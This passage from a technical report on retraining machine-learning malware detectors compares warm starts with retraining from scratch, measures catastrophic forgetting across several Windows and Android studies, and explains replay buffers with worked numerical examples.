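Verwimp, Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2025), in *Same accuracy, twice as fast*, set out to measure the saving itself. They treat the cost of training the old model as already paid, keep all the old data, and count how many weight updates the continued model needs to match a model trained from scratch on everything:

speed-up = updates the scratch model needs to reach its final accuracy ÷ updates the continued model needs to reach that accuracy

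A speed-up of 2 means half the compute, because both models have the same design and batch size. If the continued model never reaches the target accuracy, it has no speed-up.

Their main test used a ResNet-18 that had learned 70 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and then received the other 30. Plain continued training reached 65.3% and never matched the 65.9% of training from scratch. They then changed four parts of the training process:

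- **Starting weights.** They applied shrink and perturb, with λ = 0.4.
- **Loss function.** They added a penalty that pulls the weights towards the network's original random values, which limits the loss of plasticity while training proceeds.
- **Choice of old examples.** They sampled the easiest 10% and the hardest 10% of old examples a tenth as often as the rest. The easiest contain nothing more to learn, and the network never learns the hardest, some of which may have wrong labels.
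- **Learning-rate schedule.** They lowered the learning rate over a quarter of the usual number of updates, because the continued model needs less time to settle.

| Change to continued training | Best accuracy | Speed-up over training from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3% | never matched it |
| Shrink and perturb | 66.4% | 1.20 |
| Penalty towards the original weights | 68.6% | 1.66 |
| Fewer very easy and very hard examples | 66.7% | 1.31 |
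| Quarter-length schedule | 64.2% | never matched it |
| All four | 68.3% | 5.32 |

The 5.32-fold speedup overstates what the old weights contribute, because some of the changes also help a model trained from scratch. Adding the new penalty alone raised the accuracy of training from scratch to 67.9%. Compared with that stronger baseline, the full combination was 4.34 times as fast with the quarter-length schedule and 2.56 times as fast with a half-length one. Verwimp and colleagues' main reported figure is a saving of up to 2.7 times. The half-length schedule also worked on four other image datasets, but there the comparison was with the plain scratch model.

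| Data (old classes + new classes) | From scratch | Plain continued training | All four changes | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (8 + 2) | 83.3% | 81.4% | 84.3% | 2.92 |
| Adaptiope product photos (100 + 23) | 74.6% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 2.24 |
| ImageNet-100 (80 + 20) | 62.3% | 62.2% | 66.3% | 3.09 |
| ImageNet-200 (180 + 20) | 55.2% | 53.5% | 58.5% | 2.75 |

The saving grew as the share of new data shrank. The quarter-length schedule was 4.47 times as fast as the stronger scratch model with 90 old classes and 10 new ones, but it never matched that model with 30 old and 70 new. A weekly malware update adds a very small share of new data, which should favour continuing from the old weights. The speed-up also increased with each update when Verwimp and colleagues started with 50 classes and added five at a time, ten times over.

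Most of these tests add new classes, whereas a malware detector usually keeps the same two. The closest match is a test in which the old data was product photographs from a shopping site and the new data was customers' own photographs of the same 123 kinds of product. In that test, plain continued training was nearly as fast as the modified version but ended with considerably lower accuracy.

In the worked example, a speed-up of 2.56 would cut the first year's weekly retraining from 7,956 million sample passes to about 3,100 million. The example assumes two epochs instead of ten, a factor of 5, which is slightly more optimistic than Verwimp and colleagues' best results against the stronger scratch model. The operator would also have to store the network's original random weights and record, during the first training, how early the network learned each example.

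Their measurements complicate Ash and Adams's explanation of the penalty. New examples produced larger gradients than old ones when training resumed, but the difference disappeared after about 100 of some 39,000 updates, and giving new and old examples equal shares of each batch did not help. The imbalance may still do harm in those first updates, or shrinking the weights may work for another reason.

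The penalty also varies with the task. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) cites a 2024 image-classification study by Shen and colleagues in which the gap between warm-started and fresh networks was negligible after ten rounds when training used all the earlier data. *Meta-learning accelerates detector design optimization* (2026), a non-security study, compared two kinds of warm start on growing data sets and found that the better one changed from task to task. The researchers ran three short trials of each to choose between them, and an operator could do the same.

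### The stability gap

A network can get worse on old data for a while after training resumes, even if it ends up better. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, found this by testing networks after every weight update instead of only at the end. Accuracy on earlier data fell substantially when training on new data began, then recovered. They called this the stability gap and found it in domain-, class- and task-incremental learning. The fall was larger when the old and new data were less similar.

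Training on all the old data does not prevent the stability gap. According to *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023), the gap consistently appears in joint training from a warm start, so better replay alone cannot remove it. *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024) describes later work that found the gap even when the old and new data came from the same distribution. In *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven found the same fall in performance, followed by partial or complete recovery, in agents that learn by trial and error.

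This may be because the network already fits the old examples when training resumes, so they produce almost no gradient. The new examples produce large gradients, which move the weights away from the old solution. The old examples start to counteract this only after their loss has risen.

This matters for warm starts because their whole advantage is that training can stop early. An operator who stops too soon could release a detector at its low point on older malware. The risk depends more on the number of weight updates than on the number of epochs. With 10 million files in batches of 1,000, two epochs contain 20,000 weight updates, which probably leaves time to recover. With the 30,000 apps and batches of 1,024 in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, two epochs contain about 60. Chen, Ding and Wagner trained their own detector for at least 50 epochs each time they updated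 it, so they may never have encountered the problem.

The remedies for the warm-start penalty could make the drop in performance worse. Shrinking the weights deliberately raises the loss on old examples, and Lyle and colleagues note that perturbing or resetting weights can temporarily reduce performance. A safer stopping rule is to test the network regularly on both stored old data and new data, and to stop training when it matches the last full retrain on both.

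### Results on malware

Chen, Ding and Wagner compared warm starts with training from scratch on Android malware, using the whole labelled archive each month in both cases. They concluded that neural networks do better with warm starts, but their average F1 scores, given here as from scratch, then warm start, do not uniformly favour warm starts.

| New labels a month | Plain network, apps to 2018 | Plain network, apps to 2021 | CADE, apps to 2018 | CADE, apps to 2021 |
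|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 83.8 → 84.9 | 59.5 → 62.8 | 86.4 → 86.3 | 67.2 → 67.5 |
| 100 | 86.0 → 88.0 | 65.3 → 64.0 | 88.4 → 87.2 | 61.2 → 70.9 |
| 200 | 87.0 → 88.5 | 68.5 → 70.0 | 89.3 → 90.0 | 67.7 → 71.2 |
| 400 | 89.3 → 89.2 | 73.7 → 75.5 | 89.1 → 90.6 | 77.9 → 68.0 |

The warm start scored higher in 11 of the 16 comparisons. Averaged over all the comparisons, its lead was 1.2 points for the plain network and 0.6 points for CADE. Some of this is noise. On the newer apps, CADE trained from scratch did worse with 100 labels than with 50, and the warm-started version did worse with 400 than with 200, although more labels should help. Each version also had its own tuned settings and selected its own apps for labelling, so the starting weights were not the only difference. The results support the modest conclusion that warm starts did no consistent harm.

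Chen, Ding and Wagner's explanation is almost the reverse of Ash and Adams's. The newly labelled apps make up less than 1% of the training set, so they have little effect on a network trained from scratch. In a warm start, the new apps have the largest loss and change the weights most, which helps the detector follow the drift. Ash and Adams blamed the same imbalance for the warm-start penalty. Both explanations can be right because the test data differed. Ash and Adams's test images came from the same source as their training images, so favouring the newest examples brought no benefit. A malware detector has to classify next month's apps, which resemble the newest examples more than the oldest.

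No published study appears to have tested shrink and perturb, FIRE, Verwimp and colleagues' combination or a learning-rate reset on security data, including malware. Chen, Ding and Wagner resumed training at 1% or 5% of the initial learning rate and did not try a higher rate, so their results do not show whether a reset would have helped.

*Revisiting Concept Drift in Windows Malware Detection* (2024) compares "warm" and "cold" training with small numbers of new samples. With the fewest samples, a multilayer perceptron averaged 91% accuracy warm and 75.9% cold, and the gap narrowed as samples were added. But the paper attributes at least some of the weak cold results to inadequate training data, which suggests that the cold networks did not train on a full archive. If so, the comparison shows that old knowledge is useful when new data is scarce, but it is little help to an operator who can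 retrain on everything.

### When the input features change

Old weights are of little use if the operator replaces the detector's input features. The Android detector that Chen and colleagues used in *Is It Overkill?* connects 20,000 features to a layer of 1,024 neurons. Those connections have about 20.5 million weights, nearly all of the network's total, and each weight applies to one feature. If the operator selects a new list of 20,000 features, the old weights still fit the network's shape, but a weight learned for one permission might now apply to an unrelated web address.

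An engineer could copy the weights of features that appear in both the old and new lists and start the others at random. But the lists share fewer features as they diverge, and the copied weights were trained to work with the ones that are gone. Keeping the old list is simpler, and Chen and colleagues' fixed list kept working even though only about 2,100 of its 20,000 features still occurred in any app by the end of 2021.

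## Why does fine-tuning on new data erase earlier detections, and how much is lost?

An operator who has deleted the old data, or cannot practically train on all of it, can fine-tune the deployed detector on the newest data alone. The detector then gets better at catching new threats and usually worse at catching old ones. McCloskey and Cohen first reported large losses of this kind, known as catastrophic forgetting, in 1989, according to *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026), which studies classifiers that detect attacks in network traffic.

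Sophos took its own malware detector, trained on files from before March 2019, and fine-tuned it on April's files alone, then on May's, June's and July's. After each round, the model was better on the newest files and worse on older ones. A model trained on everything up to July was accurate on both.

Fine-tuning erases earlier detections partly because the classifier uses the same weights for old and new files. Changing a weight to suit the new files also changes the verdicts on the old ones. In a classifier with many classes, training also lowers the score of every class that is missing from the new data.

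### Shared weights in a three-feature detector

An invented example shows how shared weights cause forgetting. Suppose an Android malware detector uses three yes/no features: whether an app can read text messages, whether it sends texts to premium-rate numbers, and whether it downloads extra code after installation. The detector is a logistic classifier, which multiplies each answer (1 for yes, 0 for no) by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and turns the total s into a probability of malware, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

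In the old data, malware reads messages and texts premium numbers, written as (1, 1, 0). Harmless apps do none of the three things, so they are (0, 0, 0). Training from zero until malware scores +3 and harmless apps score −3 gives the weights (3, 3, 0) and a bias of −3. Old malware then scores 3 + 3 − 3 = 3, a 0.95 probability of being malware.

Later, new malware appears that only downloads extra code, (0, 0, 1), along with harmless messaging apps that only read messages, (1, 0, 0). The detector gives the new malware a 0.05 probability of being malicious and the messaging apps 0.50, so the operator fine-tunes it on only these two kinds of app until the malware scores about +3 and the messaging apps about −3.

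With cross-entropy loss, the gradient on each weight is (p − y) × x, where y is the label and x is the value of the feature. An example therefore changes only the weights of the features it has, plus the bias:

1. The new malware raises the third weight and the bias, by a total of 5 each.
2. The messaging apps lower the first weight and the bias, by a total of 4 each.
3. No new app texts premium numbers, so the second weight stays at 3.

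The final weights are (3 − 4, 3, 0 + 5) = (−1, 3, 5), and the final bias is −3 + 5 − 4 = −2. The table shows each score and its probability.

| Example | Before the update | After fine-tuning on new data | With weights (0, 6, 6), bias −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old malware (1, 1, 0) | +3 (0.95) | 0 (0.50) | +3 (0.95) |
| Old harmless apps (0, 0, 0) | −3 (0.05) | −2 (0.12) | −3 (0.05) |
| New malware (0, 0, 1) | −3 (0.05) | +3 (0.95) | +3 (0.95) |
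| New harmless apps (1, 0, 0) | 0 (0.50) | −3 (0.05) | −3 (0.05) |

After fine-tuning, the detector does no better than guessing on old malware, although nothing in the new data contradicts the earlier detections. Old malware and the messaging apps differ only in the second feature, whose weight stayed at 3. Old malware therefore always scores 3 higher than the messaging apps, so when training lowers the messaging apps' score from 0 to −3, the old malware's score falls from 3 to 0.

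The last column of the table shows that a single set of weights could have classified every example correctly. The second weight would have had to rise from 3 to 6, and only apps that text premium numbers can raise it. If the operator had included some old malware in the update, the gradient from those samples would have grown as their scores fell, pushing the second weight up.

Longer fine-tuning erases more of the earlier detections. If training stopped when the new scores were about +1 and −1, old malware would keep a probability of 0.88, but new malware would reach only 0.73. If training continued to +5 and −5, new malware would reach 0.99 and old malware would drop to 0.12. Researchers call this tension between learning new attack patterns and retaining old ones the stability-plasticity dilemma. Fine-tuning for few epochs at a low learning rate limits the damage, but it also limits what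 the detector learns.

A neural network has far more weights than this example, and old and new files share most of them. If a feature is absent from the new data, its first-layer weights don't change, just as the second weight stayed at 3. But later layers combine features, and almost any file can change their weights. Sophos contrasts this with how people learn, presumably by changing only small parts of the brain. Training a network adjusts all its parameters to correct each error, so it can overwrite the ones that detected older malware.

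### Missing classes lose ground with every example

A classifier that names malware families produces one score per family, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of family k = e^(score of k) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all families

With cross-entropy loss, the gradient on each score is simple:

gradient on the score of family k = probability of family k − label of family k

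The label is 1 for the file's true family and 0 for the others. Training moves scores opposite to the gradient, so training on a file raises the score of its own family and lowers the scores of all the others.

Suppose a classifier knows families A and B, and its operator adds family C. A file from family C scores 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, which gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The gradients on the scores are +0.67, +0.24 and −0.91, so training lowers the scores for A and B and raises the score for C. In joint training, files from A and B would push their own scores back up, but this doesn't happen if the new data contains only family C. The downward push on A and B weakens as their probabilities approach zero, but it never reverses.

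This harms the verdicts on old files because each family's score includes a bias that applies to every file. Suppose a file from family A originally scored 5 for A, 0 for B and 0 for C, which gave A a probability of 0.99. If fine-tuning lowers the biases of A and B by 2 each and raises C's by 4, the scores become 3, −2 and 4, and the classifier assigns the file to C with a probability of 0.73. Van de Ven and colleagues' unprotected network fits this pattern, since it seemed to recognise only the last pair of digits.

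A detector that only separates malware from harmless software usually avoids this problem, because each month's data contains both classes. An operator could still cause it by fine-tuning only on newly reported malware. Every example would then lower the score for the harmless class, and false alarms would rise.

### A year of Windows files and a hundred malware families

Rahman, Wright and Coull (2022), in *On the Limitations of Continual Learning for Malware Classification*, were among the first to measure forgetting in malware classifiers. They used a multilayer perceptron with four hidden layers of 1,024, 512, 256 and 128 neurons, and ran each experiment ten times from different random weights. They compared fine-tuning on only the new data with joint training on all the data so far. They also tested eleven remedies, most of which helped little.

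The detection experiment used EMBER 2018, a collection of 400,000 malicious and 400,000 harmless Windows files, each described by 2,381 features. The files from 2018 were split by month, and the detector was updated twelve times. Average accuracy over the year was 93.1% with fine-tuning on new data only and 95.9% with joint training. The lowest accuracy at any point was 91.3% and 93.2%, respectively.

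A gap of 2.8 points is small compared with the accuracy collapses that catastrophic forgetting was named for, but it matters at a vendor's scale. On a million files, the fine-tuned detector would make about 69,000 errors and the jointly trained one about 41,000. Forgetting may not explain the whole gap. Rahman and colleagues found that joint training became more accurate over the year, which they expected because each month added training data. By December, the jointly trained detector had learned from twelve months of files at once.

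The losses were much larger when Rahman and colleagues added malware families. From EMBER, they selected 100 families with at least 400 files each, totaling 337,035 files. The network first learned 50 families, then five more in each of ten updates, and had to identify each file's family from all those learned so far. They repeated the experiment on a smaller Android collection, released by the project that created the Drebin features. There, the network started with 10 families and learned two more at a time until it reached 18.

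The last two rows of the table below come from a test in which the network was given the small group of families each file came from, with five families per group on Windows and two on Android. Training and testing used only the scores of families in that group.

| Test | New-data-only, mean accuracy | Joint training, mean accuracy | New-data-only, lowest | Joint training, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
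| Windows detection, 12 months | 93.1% | 95.9% | 91.3% | 93.2% |
| Windows families, 50 to 100 | 26.6% | 87.7% | 9.2% | 85% |
| Android families, 10 to 18 | 45.3% | 99.0% | 19.7% | 97.5% |
| Windows families, group known | 75.7% | 97.1% | 60% | 95% |
| Android families, group known | 85.3% | 99.7% | 63.7% | 99.3% |

The mean understates forgetting by the end of the sequence because it includes the accuracy after the first round of training, when the network had nothing to forget. The lowest figure on Windows, 9.2%, is not far above the 5% that a network would score if it recognised only the five newest families and all families were the same size.

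The tests with a known group help separate the two mechanisms. Families outside the current group take no part in training, so new files cannot push their scores down. The loss on Windows shrinks from 61 points to 21, though some of that improvement comes from choosing among five families instead of a hundred, which is easier. The remaining 21-point loss shows that shared weights cause substantial forgetting even when the missing classes keep their scores.

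*FreeMOCA* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the same result with a different network, a three-layer convolutional network, which looks for local patterns in its input. On the same 50 Windows families followed by ten groups of five, average accuracy was 22.9% with fine-tuning on new data only and 88.5% with joint training. On 100 Android families with 285,582 samples, it was 26.5% and 86.1%. *FreeMOCA* also tested three other designs on the Windows data, including a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Without protection against forgetting, these reached only 13% to 18%, so a more elaborate network did not solve the problem.

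### Five years of Android apps

Results from one year of Windows detection show little about the effects of large changes in the data. In *RETROFIT*, He, Lei and colleagues (2025) followed an Android detector from 2014 to 2018, using 232,848 harmless and 26,387 malicious apps described by Drebin features. They trained a multilayer perceptron on the 2014 apps, then compared three policies: never updating it, fine-tuning it each year on that year's apps alone, and training jointly on all the apps so far.

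After each year's update, they measured F1 on held-out apps from the new year and from all earlier years. Each cell in the table shows the F1 on old apps first, then the F1 on new ones.

| Year | Never updated | Fine-tuned on new data only | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.969 / 0.834 | 0.901 / 0.940 | 0.967 / 0.924 |
| 2016 | 0.925 / 0.731 | 0.825 / 0.950 | 0.955 / 0.945 |
| 2017 | 0.873 / 0.445 | 0.621 / 0.955 | 0.952 / 0.954 |
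| 2018 | 0.759 / 0.425 | 0.656 / 0.942 | 0.943 / 0.938 |

Fine-tuning worked very well on new data. On apps from 2018, the fine-tuned detector scored 0.942, while the detector that was never updated scored 0.425. The fine-tuned detector also beat joint training on new apps every year, though by no more than 0.016. Chen, Ding and Wagner's explanation for why warm starts work may apply here, since the newest apps have little influence on a network that must also fit a large archive.

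Fine-tuning also caused a large loss on older apps. The gap between fine-tuning and joint training on old data grew from 0.066 in 2015 to 0.331 in 2017, and was 0.287 in 2018. In every year, the fine-tuned detector also scored lower on old apps than the detector that was never updated. The slightly smaller gap in 2018 does not mean that the detector had regained its earlier knowledge, because the set of old apps now included those from 2017, which it had learned only one update before.

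He and colleagues also computed a retention score. For each earlier year, they divided the detector's final F1 by the best F1 it had ever reached on that year's apps, then averaged the results. Fine-tuning only on new data scored 0.666, so the detector had lost, on average, about a third of its best F1 on the earlier years.

### Why the measured losses differ so much

Published losses range from nothing to more than 60 percentage points. The table below compares fine-tuning on new data alone with joint training, with all scores as percentages. For the two Android detection rows, Ghiani and colleagues updated the classifier every three months, tested it on past and current data together, and averaged the scores over the whole sequence.

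| Study and task | Measure | New data only | Joint training | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, Windows detection, 2018 | Mean accuracy | 93.1 | 95.9 | 2.8 |
| Ghiani and colleagues, Android detection, 2017–2019 | Mean F1 | 84.5 | 87.8 | 3.3 |
| Ghiani and colleagues, Android detection, 2014–2018 | Mean F1 | 88.8 | 93.9 | 5.1 |
| He and colleagues, Android detection, 2014–2018 | F1 on old apps after the last update | 65.6 | 94.3 | 28.7 |
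| Rahman and colleagues, Windows families | Mean accuracy | 26.6 | 87.7 | 61.1 |
| Asadi and colleagues, Windows families | Mean accuracy | 22.9 | 88.5 | 65.6 |

How much is lost depends most on the task. Family classification exposes a network to both mechanisms, while detection mostly involves the one that acts through shared weights. A family classifier is therefore likely to lose far more than a detector, even on the same files.

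Among the detection studies, the time span matters more than the number of updates. He and colleagues' four updates over four years did far more harm than Rahman and colleagues' twelve updates within one year. Rahman and colleagues noted that their data did not change dramatically during the year, so training on December's files still reinforced much of what the network had learned from January's. The small losses in Pan and colleagues' ransomware test came after only one update.

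A fine-tuned detector can miss much of the old malware and still have high accuracy if most of the test apps are harmless. Suppose it checks 1,000 old apps, of which 100 are malware, and it catches 52 of the malicious apps and raises 5 false alarms. Its F1 is 2 × 52 / (2 × 52 + 5 + 48) = 0.66, about the same as the fine-tuned detector's final score on old apps in He and colleagues' test. Its accuracy is still 94.7%, because 90% of the apps are harmless. If half of the apps were malware and the error rates stayed the same, accuracy would drop to about 76%. The Windows data had roughly equal numbers of malicious and harmless files, so the 93.1% accuracy there rules out a similar loss.

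Averaging over time also makes forgetting look milder. Ghiani and colleagues used almost the same Android data as He and colleagues, with the same number of malicious apps (26,387), but found a gap of 5 points between fine-tuning and joint training instead of 29. This is partly because their average covers early updates, when the detector had little to forget, and includes the newest data, on which fine-tuning does well. Averaging He and colleagues' scores in roughly the same way, over all four updates and with the newest year included, gives 0.80 for fine-tuning and 0.95 for joint training. The gap is then about 15 points, still three times as large as the one Ghiani and colleagues found.

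The rest may come from the training itself. Ghiani and colleagues updated every three months instead of every year, so each batch was probably closer to the one before it. They used a small network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons and limited its features to those found in the first batch. The two studies differ in several of these ways at once, so comparing them cannot show which one mattered.

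The reference point differs too. The standard formula for forgetting, as Ghiani and colleagues give it, compares a model with its own past:

forgetting on batch j = best accuracy any earlier version reached on batch j − accuracy of the current version on batch j

If a detector once classified 95% of the 2015 apps correctly and now classifies 70% correctly, its forgetting on that batch is 25 percentage points. A comparison with joint training measures how much better the detector could have been if trained on all the data, so it also counts the benefit of a larger training set.

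Retraining does not always make a detector worse on older data. *ADAPT* (2025) retrains an Android detector each month on its original labelled apps plus new apps that the detector labels itself, and does not keep the new apps from earlier months. To check for forgetting, it tests the final month's detector on the first year of test data. On one collection of apps, a neural network and XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees like LightGBM, both did worse than their earlier versions. On another, the final neural network did better than its earlier versions. XGBoost declined mainly because it missed more malware, so trees can also forget when an operator refits them without the relevant data. Some of the decline may also come from new apps that the detectors labelled wrongly.

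### Is it safe to forget extinct malware?

In all these measurements, a loss on old data counts against the detector. An operator could reasonably object that a detector doesn't need to recognise malware that nobody uses any more. On this view, a detector can score worse on apps from 2014 without protecting anyone less.

There is evidence that much malware does disappear. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) describes a four-year study of web-based malware by Rajab and colleagues at Google, which found that attackers used most exploits for only a short time. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a particular software flaw, so it becomes less useful once users install the fix. *ADAPT* lists how many files of each malware family appeared in successive periods of a Windows collection, where the Musecador family went from about 240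 files a month to about three in the next six months.

The strongest evidence for the objection comes from tests on future data. Ghiani and colleagues tested each updated detector on the current three-month batch and all later ones, which is closer to what a deployed detector has to do. On the 2014–2018 apps, average F1 was 75.1% for the detector fine-tuned on new data alone and 75.8% for the one that continued training on old and new data. On the 2017–2019 apps, both scored 82.7%. The gaps on past and current data had been 5.1 and 3.3 points. If returning threats had made up a large part of the later malware, and the fine-tuned detector had forgotten them, it should have fallen further behind.

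The opposing argument is that old families persist or return. In the collection where Musecador faded, the Berbew family fell from about 95 files a month to 65, then rose to about 200. *Eight Years of Rider Measurement in the Android Malware Ecosystem* (2018) found that some families had separate outbreaks in different periods, presumably when their developers released a new variant. Another family appeared at a very steady rate throughout. Rahman and colleagues note that the Zeus banking trojan, which dates from 2006, has grown to 556 versions across 35 families.

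Code can also survive outside its original family. *MASCOT* (2025), a study of malware source code, traced viruses and worms written around 2000 and found that malware writers had reused and modified the code for more than two decades. It had spread to other kinds of malware, including keyloggers, which record what a user types, and backdoors, which give an attacker hidden access. A detector that still recognises the old code therefore has a better chance of catching a new program built from it. Amalapuram and colleagues also point out that new variants keep similarities to earlier ones in structure and behaviour.

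Attackers could also bring back old malware deliberately. *MalCL* (2025) describes a vendor that updates its detector only on new malware, so the detector loses its ability to catch earlier threats and an attacker can get past it by reusing old malware or pieces of its code. The attack is more likely to succeed the longer it has been since the detector last trained on that malware. Rahman and colleagues warn of the same risk when vendors drop old samples from their training data. In both papers, the warning is based on what an attacker could do, not on recorded attacks. The attack would be easy to try, however, because anyone with a copy of an antivirus product can run old malware through it.

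A product that keeps signatures for known files will still block exact copies of them, whatever its classifier has forgotten. But signatures fail when an attacker slightly changes the file, as Ghiani and colleagues point out, and the product then depends on its classifier to recognise the family. They add that a small number of Android families dominate for several years, and altered versions of them keep appearing. Forgetting therefore matters most to an operator when it reduces detection of new variants of old families. Tests on the original files measure this loss only indirectly.

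Tests on future data also have a limitation, because the people who wrote the malware collected between 2014 and 2019 were not responding to the experimental detectors and had no reason to exploit what those detectors had forgotten. The near-tie in Ghiani and colleagues' future tests is good evidence about the ordinary flow of malware, but weak evidence about an attacker who looks for gaps.

How much old malware would have to return before forgetting outweighed the benefit on new malware? He and colleagues' 2018 scores allow a rough estimate. Suppose a share w of the apps that a detector faces resembles the old test data and the rest resembles the new. Averaging the F1 scores in those proportions, fine-tuning and joint training do equally well when

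0.942 × (1 − w) + 0.656 × w = 0.938 × (1 − w) + 0.943 × w

which gives w ≈ 0.014, or 1.4%. F1 scores do not combine exactly like this, and the calculation ignores both the cost of training and the old files that signatures would catch. Still, the threshold is low because fine-tuning gained so little on new apps, only 0.004, and lost so much on old ones. With Ghiani and colleagues' smaller losses, the same mistake would cost much less. An operator can estimate w from its own records by counting how many recent detections belong to families that had been quiet for a year or more, but that share could rise quickly if attackers discovered what the detector had forgotten.

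## How much old data has to be kept and replayed?

If a small share of returning malware is enough to make fine-tuning on new data alone the worse choice, an operator has good reason to keep some old data. Mixing stored old examples into an update is called replay. For malware detection, replaying a few tens of thousands of old files recovers most of the lost accuracy, and choosing them at random works almost as well as choosing them carefully. Careful selection matters more for identifying malware families, mainly when the operator can replay only a few files per family.

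### Replay step by step

1. **Store.** The operator keeps some labelled examples from each period in a buffer.
2. **Sample.** When an update is due, the training program draws old examples from the buffer.
3. **Mix.** It combines them with the new examples, so that most batches contain both.
4. **Train.** It continues from the deployed weights and minimises the usual loss on the mixture.

Afterwards, some of the new examples go into the buffer, replacing older ones if it is full. The buffer's size determines how much storage is needed, while the number of old examples drawn per update adds to N in the cost formula, so an operator can keep all the old data and replay very little of it in each update.

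The invented Android detector with three features shows how replay repairs the damage. Fine-tuning on new data alone left it with weights (−1, 3, 5) and a bias of −2, so old malware, (1, 1, 0), scored 0, which is a probability of 0.50. Suppose the operator now replays one old malware sample at a learning rate of 1. The gradient is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 on the first weight, the second weight and the bias, so each rises by 0.5. That also raises the score of the harmless messaging apps, (1, 0, 0), from −3 to −2. Training on those apps until they score −3 again lowers the first weight and the bias by 0.5 each, returning them to their earlier values. This training doesn't change the second weight, because messaging apps don't text premium numbers, so the net effect of the round is to raise that weight from 3 to 3.5.

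| Rounds of replay | Second weight | Score of old malware | Probability of malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.3 | 0.91 |
| 21 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 0.95 |

The new malware and the messaging apps end every round with the same scores as before, +3 and −3. One stored sample is enough here because all the old malware looks the same. A real archive needs samples of each kind the detector should still recognize. It should also include old harmless software, because the old harmless apps, which were not replayed, stay at a probability of 0.12 instead of their original 0.05.

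In a classifier that predicts malware families, training lowers the scores of families missing from the new data. Replay also counters this effect, because each replayed file raises the score of its own family.

### What 1%, 20% and 50% of the old data buy

Rahman, Wright and Coull (2022) tested partial replay on the same twelve months of Windows files that they used to measure forgetting. At each monthly update, they trained on the new files plus a random share of the old ones. The two end points differ slightly from the 93.1% and 95.9% in their main comparison.

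| Share of old data replayed | Mean accuracy | Errors per million files |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 70,000 |
| 1% | 93.9% | 61,000 |
| 20% | 95.0% | 50,000 |
| 50% | 95.4% | 46,000 |
| All (joint training) | 96.4% | 36,000 |

Replaying 1% of the old data closes about a quarter of the gap between no replay and joint training, and replaying 20% closes almost three fifths. Going from half of the old data to all of it still removes 10,000 errors per million files.

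Replaying 20% of the old data cut the training effort by 50%, and replaying 50% cut it by 35%. The formula for training effort gives larger savings. If all twelve months were the same size, joint training would process 1 + 2 + … + 12 = 78 months of data per epoch over the year. Replaying 20% would process the 12 new months plus a fifth of the 66 old ones, or 25.2 months, a saving of 68%. Replaying 50% would process 45 months, a saving of 42%.

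The months differed in size, but this hardly changes the predicted savings. *MADAR* (Rahman, Coull and colleagues, 2025) lists the number of files in each month, from about 42,000 in March to 100,000 in both November and December. With those counts, the predicted savings are 66% and 41%.

One possible explanation is that the smaller training sets needed more epochs. Many researchers use early stopping, which ends training when accuracy on held-out files stops improving, and a network that sees fewer files per epoch may take more epochs to reach that point. The 20% runs would have needed about 1.5 times as many epochs as joint training, and the 50% runs about 1.1 times as many. Work that doesn't depend on the amount of old data, such as testing each version, could produce a similar pattern. If that work took a quarter of the time for joint training, the 20% and 50% runs would save about 50%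 and 31%. Either way, an operator who budgets from data volume alone will probably overestimate the savings.

### Choosing files at random

Reservoir sampling is the simplest way to fill a limited buffer. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds of Replay-based Continual Learning* (2025) describes it as a common choice because every past example has an equal chance of being in the buffer. For a buffer of M examples, the program stores the first M, then keeps the nth arrival with probability M/n, replacing a randomly chosen stored example. With a buffer of 20,000, the millionth file has a 2% chance of entering.

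Every example seen so far has an equal chance of being in the buffer. After n arrivals, that chance is M/n. The next arrival evicts a given buffered example with probability M/(n + 1) × 1/M = 1/(n + 1), so the example stays with probability n/(n + 1). Its overall chance of being in the buffer is then M/n × n/(n + 1) = M/(n + 1), the same as the new arrival's. The operator doesn't need to store the whole stream or know its length in advance.

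Random sampling preserves the archive's imbalances. In *Understanding Regression in Continual Learning for Malware Detection* (2025), an earlier Android paper, Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues used buffers of only 100 or 200 apps, against 5,000 new training apps per update. Nine tenths of the apps were harmless, so a random buffer of 200 holds about 20 malware samples. A family that makes up 5% of the malware would be missing from such a buffer 36% of the time.

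The researchers suggest this may explain why their own method caught less malware than the others. That method combined the 200-app buffer with a penalty for changing verdicts the previous version got right. But plain replay with a buffer of only 100 apps caught malware at a high and steady rate in the same tests, so the penalty is at least as likely a cause. Joint training still did better overall on past and current data.

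### Choosing typical files

iCaRL, which Rebuffi and colleagues published in 2017 for image classification, chooses examples that represent the average of their class:

1. Run every file of a family through the network, take the list of numbers that its last hidden layer produces for each file, and average the lists.
2. Pick the files to store one at a time, each time taking the one that brings the average of the chosen files closest to the family's average. This is called herding.
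3. In later updates, train on the new files and the stored ones, with an extra term that holds the network's outputs for old families near their previous values.
4. Assign an unknown file to the family whose stored files have the nearest average.

In Rahman, Wright and Coull's 2022 tests on 100 Windows malware families, iCaRL reached a mean accuracy of 62.8%, compared with 26.6% for fine-tuning on new data only and 87.7% for joint training.

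This method may work badly on malware because a family's files can be scattered. When *MADAR* plotted Windows malware from January 2018, the larger families split into several separate groups. Suppose that, on some scale, half of family A's files are around 0 and half are around 10, while family B's files are around 3. A's average is 5, so a file from A at 0 is closer to B's average, and step 4 assigns it to B. iCaRL averages the files' representations inside the network, where training can pull a family together, so scattering is a plausible but unproven reason for the poor result.

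### Choosing varied files

The method in *MADAR* tries to cover the variety within each family as well as its typical members. It first divides the malware part of the replay budget among the families, in one of two ways:

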